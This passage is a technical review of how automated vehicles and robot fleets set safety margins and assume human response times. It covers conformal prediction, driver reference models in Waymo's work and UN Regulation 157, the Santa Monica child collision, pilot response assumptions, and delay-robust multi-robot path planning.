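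In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) derived values from nearly three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. Their program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, found moments that matched any of four situations from the standard, and recorded how other road users moved. They took the largest value in each category as the limit.

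| Road user | Quantity | Largest value | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Braking | 2.01 m/s² | 328 |
| Cyclist ahead | Braking | 2.46 m/s² | 132 |
| Pedestrian ahead, walking in the road | Braking | 0.95 m/s² | 3 |
| Car behind | Acceleration | 2.66 m/s² | 352 |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Speed | 8.24 m/s | 1,464 |

The limit for the car ahead is far too low for general use, because the recordings evidently contain no emergency stop by the car ahead. With a response time of 1 s and the other values from the earlier RSS example, this limit gives a safe distance of about 6 m, including Koopman and colleagues' correction. The German limit gives 61.5 m.

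The method fails altogether for minimum braking, where it takes the smallest value recorded. That value was 0.0001 m/s² for cars, because drivers with no reason to stop hardly braked. Certad and colleagues left out response time because the recordings contained no information about it.

### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction calculates a margin from how wrong a predictor has been before. The designer runs it on *N* recordings that played no part in its training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the margin is the error in position

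k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If *k* is greater than *N*, there are too few recordings and the margin is infinite.

Suppose a predictor assumes that oncoming cars hold their speed, and in nine recordings its position errors after 5 s were 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 3.1, 3.9, 4.6 and 7.5 m. For 80% coverage, *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is the eighth smallest error, 4.6 m. For 90% coverage, *k* is 9 and the margin is 7.5 m. For 95% coverage, *k* is 9.5 rounded up to 10, which exceeds the number of recordings, so the designer would need at least 19 recordings.

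The method works because a tenth error from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 4.6 m. This holds however the errors are distributed and however good the predictor is, although a poor predictor results in a wide margin.

The coverage level can decide whether the agent turns. In the left-turn example, the constant-speed forecast puts the oncoming car 5 m short of the conflict point after 5 s. The agent turns with the 80% margin of 4.6 m but waits with the 90% margin of 7.5 m.

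By the same reasoning, a recorded maximum is more reliable when it comes from more cases. If future traffic resembles the campus recordings, a car ahead will brake harder than the largest of 328 recorded values about once in 329 cases. For pedestrians walking in the road, with only three recorded cases, the chance of exceeding the maximum would be one in four.

The stated coverage is an average over both the recordings the designer might have collected and different situations. With only nine recordings, a nominal 80% margin has a 7% chance of covering less than 60% of future cases. A margin can also cover nearly every car on an open road but miss many at a busy intersection.

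### When a new plan changes the traffic

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the recordings, but the agent's own plan can change that source. Suppose engineers record pedestrians while a car passes at a generous distance. The pedestrians hardly react, so the forecast errors are small, and so is the margin based on them. That small margin lets the planner drive closer to pedestrians, who now step aside or hesitate, so the forecast errors are larger than those in the recordings.

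Even a modest change can matter. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on the damage. If the intended miss rate is ε, the actual rate can rise to as much as

ε + (N / (N + 1)) · (2d − d²)

where *d*, between 0 and 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new error distributions give to any event. With many recordings and d = 0.05, a 10% miss rate can nearly double, to 19.75%.

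Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes near. They deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. A margin of about 0.54 m around the predicted path, calculated once and then kept, should have contained the pedestrian's actual path in 90% of runs but contained it in almost none. Recalculating the margin after each change of plan also failed at first, because each margin was based on the previous plan. However, a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region isn't necessarily hit, especially if they are moving away from the car.

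Their solution adds an allowance for the next change of plan before the car carries it out. Let *r* be the current margin, *q* the margin calculated from new recordings under the current plan, and *κ* the most that others' movement can shift for each meter of change in the margin. If *q* is smaller than *r*, the next margin is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

For r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, this gives 1.2 m. The margin shrinks by 0.8 m, which could shift the pedestrian by up to 0.4 m. Adding that shift to q gives 1.2 m again. In the pedestrian simulation, the margin settled near 0.78 m and coverage stayed at the 90% target.

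A second simulation, with drones, shows that the allowance is not always needed. The margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and none of the methods caused a collision, even those without the allowance. The other drones had learned in training to avoid collisions, so a change of plan had little effect on them.

The proof depends on knowing a safe starting margin and a valid *κ*. A valid *κ* for people may be hard to find, because a small change in a car's speed can turn a decision to wait into a decision to cross. The method also needs new recordings after every change. In the pedestrian simulation, this meant 1,000 runs each time, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a road.

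Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead recalculate the margin repeatedly, moving it most of the way to the new value each time, until it stops changing. In simulations of two and three vehicles, they compared this with calculating the margin only once.

| Vehicles and method | Target miss rate | Actual miss rate | Reached goal without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, margin calculated once | 15% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
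| Two, margin recalculated | 15% | 12.35% | 96.5% |
| Two, margin recalculated and predictor retrained | 15% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three, margin calculated once | 10% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three, margin recalculated | 10% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| Three, margin recalculated and predictor retrained | 10% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The single margin was too wide for two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too narrow for three. A designer therefore cannot assume that others' reactions always make a margin too narrow. Recalculation brought the miss rate close to the target in both cases, but with three vehicles the margins began to change again when the researchers continued without retraining the predictor. The guarantee applies only once the process has settled, and the proof that it will settle assumes that others react weakly enough to each change.

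Later work tries to close this gap for groups of agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some earlier methods guarantee only that the process settles or that coverage is right on average over the long run. It uses limits on how far errors can change, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do, and divides the calculation among the agents.

Traffic can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's plan. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the changes that can invalidate a margin, and uses a more robust form of conformal prediction to allow for them.

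### Why accuracy on recordings can mislead

The same effect weakens open-loop tests, the usual way of comparing predictors. A forecast that an oncoming car will hold its speed may be right in a recording where a human driver waited to turn, but wrong once an automated car relies on it and turns.

Tran and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained the learned predictors on traffic from a simulator, then had a simulated car drive with eight of the ten predictors in 50 scenarios each. They used two planners, the simple RVO and the more sophisticated DESPOT. The driving score combined distance from others, average speed and smoothness.

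The predictors' accuracy on recordings did not correlate significantly with driving quality. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better when it used predictors with larger errors. When Tran and colleagues measured the errors during the drives, higher accuracy correlated with better driving. Measuring on recordings rather than during drives accounted for 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving quality with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. Counting only the closest of several predicted paths also reduced the mismatch, but by less.

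Computing time explained part of the rest. The planner, DESPOT, examines many possible futures before each action, so it can examine fewer of them when the predictor is slow. To separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy, Tran and colleagues slowed the simulated world to give the planner 10 or 30 times as long to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Driving score at normal speed | With 10 times as long | With 30 times as long |
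|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a neural network that uses the map | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Matching with similar past paths | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

At normal speed, the constant-speed forecast led to the best driving because it took almost no time to compute. With 30 times as long to compute, the LSTM scored 0.005 higher than constant speed, but that difference is too small to mean much over 50 scenarios. HiVT still scored below constant speed, so computing time was not its only disadvantage in this test.

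The results come from one simulator that gave the planner perfect perception, and they cover only predictors available by 2023. DESPOT rarely caused collisions, so the safety part of the score counted how often the car came within 1 m of others.

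## How quickly people are assumed to respond

Certad and colleagues could not derive a response time from their drone video. More video would not have fully solved the problem, because the same person responds faster to some events than to others, and it is often unclear when the event began. Regulators and companies also use an assumed human response as the standard an automated car has to meet, so the assumption affects more than an agent's own decisions.

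### Why there is no single value

The traditional view treats response time as a property of the person, equal to the total time the brain takes to detect a stimulus, identify it, decide what to do and start to act. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites an influential set of values that Green proposed in 2000: 0.7 to 0.75 s for an expected event, 1.25 s for an unexpected one and 1.5 s for a sudden intrusion. The 0.7 and 1.5 s in the left-turn example match the lowest and highest of these values. The RSS formula also uses a single response time.

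These response times depend on how urgent the situation is. Engström and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo describe an analysis of many experiments in which the car ahead braked. The average response time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 s between studies, and the time gap between the cars when the braking began explained 88% of the variation. Drivers responded sooner when the gap was shorter. A fixed response time taken from one of these experiments would therefore be wrong for most of the others.

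What drivers expect also affects when they respond. A driver following another car toward a red light expects that car to brake and may already be slowing when its brake lights come on, so it makes little sense to time the response from the brake lights.

Many conflicts have no obvious moment from which to measure a driver's response time. Suppose a car on a side road approaches a main road at a steady 10 m/s and fails to yield. It comes into view 60 m from the main road, passes the last point where it could stop comfortably (braking at 3 m/s²) after 4.3 s, and enters the main road after 6 s. If a driver on the main road brakes at 5.5 s, their response time is 5.5 s from when the car came into view, 1.2 s from when it could no longer stop comfortably, and −0.5 s from when it entered the main road.

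Some responses are slow because waiting is sensible. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) cites a British simulator study in which an oncoming car suddenly steered toward the participant's lane. Participants typically braked or steered 3.5 to 4.5 s after the car began that movement. They could not tell at first whether it would keep crossing or turn back, and swerving the wrong way could have caused a crash. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which drivers see a stimulus, wait and then respond, and criticizes earlier research for applying general reaction times to different kinds of conflict.

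In the left-turn example, an oncoming driver who responded after 1.5 s could avoid the conflict by braking at 0.4 m/s². After 3.5 s, the driver would have to brake at 2.2 m/s², and after 4.5 s, at 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. A car turning across the road is a different threat from one steering into the driver's lane, so the same delays may not apply to both. But an agent that always assumes 1.5 s is using far too short a delay for at least one kind of conflict with an oncoming car.

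### Response as a build-up of surprise

Engström and colleagues propose measuring response time from the first observation that contradicts what the driver expected. In their account, a driver begins with a belief, such as that the car ahead will keep going. Brake lights and the growing image of the car are evidence against that belief, and the driver acts when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold.

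Drivers respond faster to urgent events in this model because evidence reaches the response threshold sooner. Suppose the threshold is 2 units. If the car ahead brakes hard and evidence arrives at 4 units a second, the driver responds after 0.5 s. If the car slows gently and evidence arrives at 1 unit a second, the response takes 2 s, although the driver is just as alert. A lower threshold would speed up both responses but cause more braking for harmless events.

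In the practical version, people watch each recording and mark when the surprising evidence began, following written rules. Engström and colleagues fitted this version to real rear-end crashes and near-crashes. As *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains, the result is a straight line:

response time = a + b · (ramp-up time)

The ramp-up time is how long the conflict takes to develop. Waymo calls the resulting reference driver NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This driver is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so it sets a higher standard than the average driver.

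The value of *a* determines how strict the comparison is. Lowering it by 0.2 s makes the reference driver respond 0.2 s sooner in every conflict, and a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m in that time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* compares this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with NIEON as one of several tests, so the company chooses both the model and its strictness.

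Marking recordings by hand is slow, and two people may disagree about when a surprise began. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, calculate surprise from a learned predictor instead. The oldest measure they consider is

surprise = −log P(x)

where *P(x)* is the probability the predictor gave to what then happened. Using natural logarithms, an event with a probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. They also introduce a measure that compares an older prediction with a newer one for the same future moment. It rises only when something that seemed unlikely becomes more likely, so it ignores news that merely confirms what the driver expected.

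In two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn, the measures peaked around the surprising movement. The designer still had to choose how old the first prediction should be, and an older one made the new measure start rising earlier. Automating the calculation thus removes human judgment from each recording, but this setting still shifts the point from which response time is measured in all of them.

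### From response time to a whole driver

NIEON predicts when a driver responds. In June, Waymo (2026) announced a successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, which also models how the driver responds. ReD builds on a model by Schumann and colleagues in which a simulated driver follows a plan. At each step, the driver observes the other car, predicts several paths it might take and checks how well the current plan would turn out. Poor expected outcomes add to a running total of surprise, and the driver makes a new plan when the total reaches a threshold.

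In one simulation, two cars are moving at 15 m/s, 1.5 s apart, when the front car brakes. The simulated driver takes 0.6 s to notice, because people cannot see very slow changes in an object's size. Surprise takes another 0.6 s to reach the threshold, and moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 s. The total response time is 1.4 s, but none of the three parts is a general human constant. When the cars are 1 s apart at 25 m/s, noticing takes only 0.2 s.

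Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on braking cars ahead and on the oncoming car that changes lanes. Without tuning it further, they tested it on a Canadian simulator study in which a car turns right on a red light into the participant's path. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 s of the participants'. This is good evidence that the approach extends to a new kind of conflict, but it comes from one study with 26 people in each of two versions.

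The model also shows how trust in others slows people's reactions. The simulated driver assumes at first that other drivers will obey the rules, so it expects the turning car to yield. When the researchers removed that assumption, the simulated driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision at the intersection. But it became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because it had to plan for everything another car could physically do.

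A realistic model of human driving can set too low a standard for a benchmark. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car test, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans cut this to 52%. If the realistic version were the benchmark, an automated car could crash in most of those runs and still match it. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, which is a stronger claim than saying it resembles the people in a simulator study.

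According to the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), Waymo employed four of the seven authors and paid for part of the work at Delft University of Technology. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check how the model behaves in other conflicts.

### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

Regulators also need a reference driver to compare automated systems against. UN Regulation 157, which predates the UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways. It requires them to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, and describes two computer models to help decide which collisions such a driver could prevent. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues,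 2023) explains how testers simulate many versions of a situation with a reference driver, note which ones end in a collision, and compare the automated system's results in the same versions.

The situations include a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in close ahead. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model handles it. Both models can brake but not steer.

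The competent and careful driver model, or "threshold model" for short, uses fixed thresholds. The modeled driver ignores the other car's sideways movement until that car is more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane, then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to begin braking, 1.15 s in total. After that, the driver brakes only if the time to collision, calculated from the distance ahead and the closing speed, is under 2 s. The braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 s. The regulation does not explain where these values come from, although a Japanese industry document gives some background. Wang and colleagues report that the parameters came from emergency stops by trained drivers.

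The effect of the fixed wait depends on how fast the other car changes lanes. In the 1.15 s before the threshold model brakes, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s moves 0.6 m, while one moving sideways at 1.5 m/s moves 1.7 m, about its own width.

Braking half a second earlier can prevent a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, and they are 20 m apart when the other car leaves its 0.375 m zone. After 1.15 s, when the model starts braking, the gap is 8.5 m. The model needs 9.5 m to remove the speed difference, so if the other car is in the lane by then, the ego vehicle hits it at about 4 m/s. A driver who began braking 0.5 s earlier would have had 13.5 m and avoided the collision.

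The Fuzzy Safety Model, or "fuzzy model", handles a cut-in without a fixed wait of this kind. It predicts whether the other car's path will cross its own and rates the danger on two scales from 0 to 1. One measures whether a cautious driver would already be slowing down, and the other measures whether a crash is imminent. While the imminent-crash score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the caution score, up to 4 m/s², so a caution score of 0.5 produces 2 m/s². Once the imminent-crash score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². The fuzzy model can therefore brake early and gently in situations where the threshold model does nothing at first and then brakes hard.

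### A test on real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues found no published test of either model on crashes or near-crashes, so they ran one. They used recordings from SHRP2, a US study that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. They reconstructed both cars' movements in 38 cut-ins where a driver had braked just in time, then removed the driver's braking and let each model control the car instead. The other car always followed its recorded path.

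| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Other car still fully in its own lane when braking began | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model braked in 34 of the 38 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human. In the other four events, it never braked and did not crash. In three of these four, the time to collision was above 2 s by the time the model was ready to brake. The fuzzy model braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events.

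The threshold model crashed in three (13%) of the 24 events that tested whether it could avoid a crash. In the other 14 events, the cars would not have touched even if nobody had braked, so the crash rate across all 38 understates the problem.

All three collisions involved a car that changed lanes quickly. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model responds late because it uses only the other car's position and then applies the same 1.15 s delay however fast the car is moving sideways. Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), proposes a definition of the start of a lane change that also includes sideways speed.

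The fuzzy model has the opposite weakness. It reacted to small sideways movements well before the lane change, and in five events it reacted more than 2 s before the human did. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Some of these early reactions may have been slight, because the model is designed to brake gently at first and the comparison covers only when braking began. But an earlier study of everyday highway traffic found that the model often reacted to cars that never left their lane.

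The human drivers' perfect record comes largely from how the researchers chose the events, since a near-crash is by definition an event where the driver avoided a crash. This selection probably distorts the results only slightly, because only 3 of the 685 cut-ins in the original set were crashes. The researchers also left out events with distracted drivers, which favors the humans, and events where the driver steered away, because the models cannot steer.

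Other choices make the human drivers look worse. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of US license holders, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards later. SHRP2 found most of its near-crashes by searching for hard braking or swerving, so a driver who saw the cut-in coming and slowed early would not appear among them. Olleja and colleagues believe their drivers were average or somewhat worse. If they are right, a careful driver would have braked even sooner, which makes the threshold model look worse and the fuzzy model's early braking somewhat easier to defend.

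If the threshold model crashes where a careful person would not, testers may class a preventable collision as unpreventable and pass an automated car that has the same collision. The fuzzy model can instead make the approval test too strict. Suppose a car drifts slightly toward the lane line, stays there for a second or two, then suddenly cuts in. The fuzzy model may avoid a crash only because it braked at the first drift, which a careful person would have ignored. An automated car could fail for not braking that early. It could also pass by copying the model, but then it would brake for harmless movements, which can annoy passengers and surprise the driver behind.

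The threshold model's error is the more dangerous of the two because it can allow an unsafe system to pass. The study covers only cut-ins, but the regulation also applies the models when the car ahead brakes or when it changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), she came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

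Waymo did not name the model or publish the response time, braking force or distance behind the 14 mph figure, but the two impact speeds allow a rough estimate of how much sooner the car braked than the modeled human would have. If both brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 s. The claimed advantage therefore comes from braking about 0.3 s sooner, which is plausible for a computer but small compared with the variation in human response times. A slightly different assumption about the human's response time would noticeably change the 14 mph figure.

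The comparison also assumes that the human would have been driving at 17 mph. Koopman objects to this in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He thinks Waymo's public position follows the logic of NIEON, which starts when the conflict becomes visible, and he argues that a careful driver would have been more cautious before the child appeared. Children running out between cars are a normal part of school drop-off. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records.

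The same rough numbers support him. If the attentive human takes 1 s to respond and hits the child at 14 mph after starting at 17 mph, the car must have been 8.9 m away when she appeared. From 12 mph, the same driver would have stopped in 7.4 m, before reaching her. From 15 mph, the driver would have hit her at about 8 mph. Driving 5 mph slower would have helped more than braking 0.3 s sooner. This calculation can't establish what a careful driver would have done on that street, and a human who saw no reason to slow down might have been going faster than 17 mph.

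In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. The document mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings from March 3, drawn partly from the car's cameras and a school security camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was moving at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign and ran between it and the SUV ahead. The findings confirm the car's speed before braking, but do not include the impact speed, a probable cause, or an assessment of Waymo's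 comparison with a human.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged. This footage would help settle whether there were earlier signs to respond to. ReD might also allow a fairer comparison, because Waymo says it can model a driver who anticipates a risk before any conflict exists. The result would still depend on the assumptions about streets near schools built into the simulated driver.

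### Pilots who have to follow an instruction

An aircraft's collision avoidance system has to assume how quickly the pilot will respond. TCAS, the system on most airliners, tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that the pilot starts the maneuver 5 s after the first instruction and accelerates at a quarter of *g*. For later instructions that strengthen or reverse the first, they assumed a delay of 2.5 s and slightly higher acceleration. The shorter delay makes sense because the pilot is already alert and has a hand on the controls.

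Suppose the first instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 m/s) and comes 25 s before the aircraft would meet. A pilot who starts after 5 s gains about 140 m of height by the time they would meet, and one who starts after 10 s gains about 100 m. Each second of delay reduces the gain by 7.6 m. An error of a few seconds in the assumed delay can be harmless or serious in a given encounter, depending on how much separation the system planned for.

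ACAS X, the newer family of systems intended to replace TCAS, treats the pilot's response as uncertain. Its designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process in which the pilot may respond at once, late or not at all, and calculated the best instructions in advance. In a simple version of this model, a pilot has a one-in-five chance of starting to respond in any given second. The average delay is then 5 s, but 11% of pilots have still not started after 10 s. A design that accounts for these slower pilots, instead of assuming a delay of exactly 5 s, can give the instruction earlier or choose a maneuver that still works if the pilot is slow, although earlier instructions also mean more unnecessary ones.

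The uncertainty is easier to manage here than on the road, because pilots train for these instructions and the response time clearly starts when the instruction sounds.

### Remote operators

When a driverless car asks a remote person for help, network delay adds to the time the person takes to respond. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the curb. The car was already stationary, so a few seconds of delay made little difference, but the same delay during a maneuver could make the person's answer useless.

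In the left-turn example, suppose the oncoming car is 80 m away when the agent asks an operator whether to turn, and the answer takes 3 s. When the "go" arrives, the oncoming car is 35 m away and will reach the conflict point in 2.3 s. The answer was right for the scene the operator saw, but it is dangerous by the time the agent receives it, and improving the operator's judgment would not help.

The remote-assistance method in *LAVQA* accounts for the delay before an operator's answer takes effect. It shows the operator the areas where a collision could occur by then, allowing for the movement of other road users. These areas grow with the expected delay. In closed-loop simulation, the method reduced collision rates more than eightfold compared with methods that ignored the delay.

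That is a large effect, but ignoring the delay is a weak alternative to compare against. A car could instead discard answers that arrive too late, or check them against fresh sensor data before moving. The marked areas also depend on a good estimate of how long the operator will take, and an operator who is surprised or unsure what the picture shows will probably take longer than usual.

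## Delay in route planning and fleets

A late answer from a remote operator affects one car. When a central planner gives every warehouse robot a timetable, one late robot can cause a collision even if the others are on time. Drivers who follow traffic reports affect one another even without a shared timetable, because each driver's choice changes the travel times in the next report.

### One late robot

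Multi-agent path finding is the problem of getting a group of robots to their destinations without collisions. The planner divides the floor into cells and time into steps. At each step a robot either moves to a neighboring cell or waits, and no two robots may occupy the same cell or swap cells. Standard planners assume that the robots carry out the plan perfectly. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) points out that these planners also assume robots can accelerate instantly.

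Suppose a plan puts robot A in cell X at step 5 and robot B in X at step 6. The plan is valid, but it assumes that A leaves on time. If A is delayed by one step, it is still in X at step 6, and B runs into it despite following its own timetable exactly.

### Plans with built-in slack

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing*, Atzmon, Stern and colleagues (2020) call a plan *k*-robust if it stays collision-free when each robot is delayed by up to *k* steps in total. They prove that a plan is *k*-robust exactly when no two robots are due in the same cell within *k* steps of each other. For *k* = 1, B therefore can't enter X before step 7, so the planner has it wait one step. If A is then one step late, it leaves X just in time. For *k* = 2, B would enter at step 8.

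To find the shortest *k*-robust plan, they adapt a standard method called conflict-based search:

1. Find the shortest route for each robot, ignoring the others.
2. Look for a cell that two robots use within *k* steps of each other. If there is none, the plan is finished.
3. Make two copies of the plan. In each copy, bar one of the two robots from that cell for *k* + 1 steps, starting when the first robot is there.
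4. Find a new route for the barred robot in each copy.
5. Return to step 2 with whichever unfinished plan has the fewest total steps.

In the example, the search bars either A or B from X during both steps 5 and 6. Barring B gives the repaired plan. These two options don't exclude any 1-robust plan, because no such plan lets both robots use X during those two steps.

The table shows average results, where total steps include waiting.

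| Test | Measure | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots, open 8 × 8 grid | Total steps | 49 | 51 | 54 |
| | Planning time | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.90 s |
| 15 robots, warehouse | Total steps | 435.8 | 436.8 | 438.6 |
| | Planning time | 1.8 s | 2.1 s | 12.7 s |

The slack adds little to the routes, especially in the larger warehouse, where robots have more ways around each other. It has a greater effect on computing time. With 15 robots on a 16 × 16 grid, the planner solved 49 of 50 problems within five minutes for k = 0, but only 35 for k = 2 and 13 for k = 4.

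The slack also has to last for the whole trip. If each move has a 10% chance of failing and a robot makes 20 moves, it will be more than two steps late on 38% of trips. With a 1% chance, that falls to about 0.1%. Once a robot is more than *k* steps late, the plan no longer guarantees that it will avoid collisions, though it will only collide if another robot is due in the same cell. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) criticizes robust plans as slow to compute and overly cautious, and instead adds waits to an ordinary plan after a delay happens.

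### Planning with delay probabilities

Some robots are late more often than others, and a planner can account for this. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities* (Ma, Kumar and Koenig, 2016) gives each robot a probability *p* that a move fails and has to be repeated, so a move takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average. The planner finds a route for each robot, then estimates when the robot will reach each cell, including any wait for others to go first. If two routes conflict, it bars one robot or the other from the conflicting move, as in conflict-based search, and continues with the plan that has the earliest estimated finish.

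The estimate is somewhat optimistic. If two robots each have a 50% chance of failing to move at each step, each takes two steps on average to complete one move, but the slower of the two takes 2.67 on average. The planner uses 2 because the exact calculation would take too long for a whole fleet. On one test grid, it predicted that all robots would finish after 63 steps, but the simulated average was 71.

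With 35 robots and failure probabilities of up to 50%, the planner solved 18 of 20 problems, each in under half a second. A comparable planner that assumed perfect execution solved only two within five minutes, and those two plans took 1% and 14% longer to carry out. But the new planner solved 68% of problems with 100 robots, 10% with 150 and none with 200.

The probabilities make the routes more efficient, but a separate rule prevents collisions during execution. Ma and colleagues compared three such rules on the same plans. The table shows one of the grids with 35 robots.

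| Rule during execution | Steps until all robots finish | Collisions per run | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wait for a late robot | 67.8 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Wait for robots due earlier in the next cell | 71.3 | 0 | 267 |
| Keep all robots in lockstep | 140.3 | 0 | 23,109 |

Having robots wait only where two routes share a cell removed every collision and took 5% longer. Under this rule, a wrong delay probability can slow the fleet but can't cause a collision. Without such a rule, robots following a *k*-robust timetable can collide if *k* is too low.

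### Fixing the order but not the times

*Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel et al., 2019) applies the same idea to robots that need time to speed up and slow down. The method links each robot's actions in a finished plan in order. Wherever two robots use the same cell, it adds a link from the first robot's departure to the second robot's arrival. The controller sends a robot its next action only when the other robots have completed every linked action that must come before it. In the example, B may enter X once A reports that it has left, whether that happens at step 6 or step 60.

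Building these links takes little computing. The time grows at most with the square of the number of robots times the square of the longest plan's length. *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (2024) proves that the controller can drop the plan's waiting actions because the times no longer matter. It also warns that the original method creates many redundant links, which use memory and communication.

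The controller can plan ahead while the robots are moving. It chooses a future point on each robot's current route, makes sure no action before these points depends on one after them, and starts the new plan from those points. The Munich race car handled its planning delay in a similar way, but the warehouse planner needed 15 s on average, compared with a tenth of a second for the car.

In a simulation with 50 robots, 600 shelves and eight packing stations, the stations were in use 24% of the time over the first 500 s. No robots collided, and none had to stop to wait for the planner. When the robots moved in lockstep, the stations were in use 9% of the time. The lockstep version also stopped the fleet during planning, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from relaxing the timing.

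The guarantee assumes that robots stay close to their routes, eventually finish each action and report it promptly. The plan must also allow a safe order, which is impossible if four robots move in a circle on a 2 × 2 block, because each would wait forever for the one ahead to leave. *CREST* (2026), a method for rearranging warehouse shelves, avoids this by starting from 1-robust plans, in which every link leads to a later step and the links therefore can't form a circle.

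Progress reports can be late too. Atzmon and colleagues simulated ten robots that shared their positions only every few steps, with a 10% chance of delay per move. The order rule still prevented collisions, but even when A left on time, B might have to wait for the news. The average total rose from 48.7 steps with immediate reports to 58.7 with reports every four steps and 65.8 with reports every six. Some of this increase may come from the plans, which had more slack when reports were less frequent.

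A fleet that replans after delays instead of using the order rule needs that slack to stay safe. If robots report every four steps, a delay can go unnoticed for four steps, so the safety proof requires a 4-robust plan.

### When a robot stays late

The order rule can spread a long delay through the fleet. If A is ten steps late, B may have to wait even though it could have crossed X first, and the robots behind B may have to wait too. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) notes that delays can greatly reduce a plan's quality even when the method guarantees safety.

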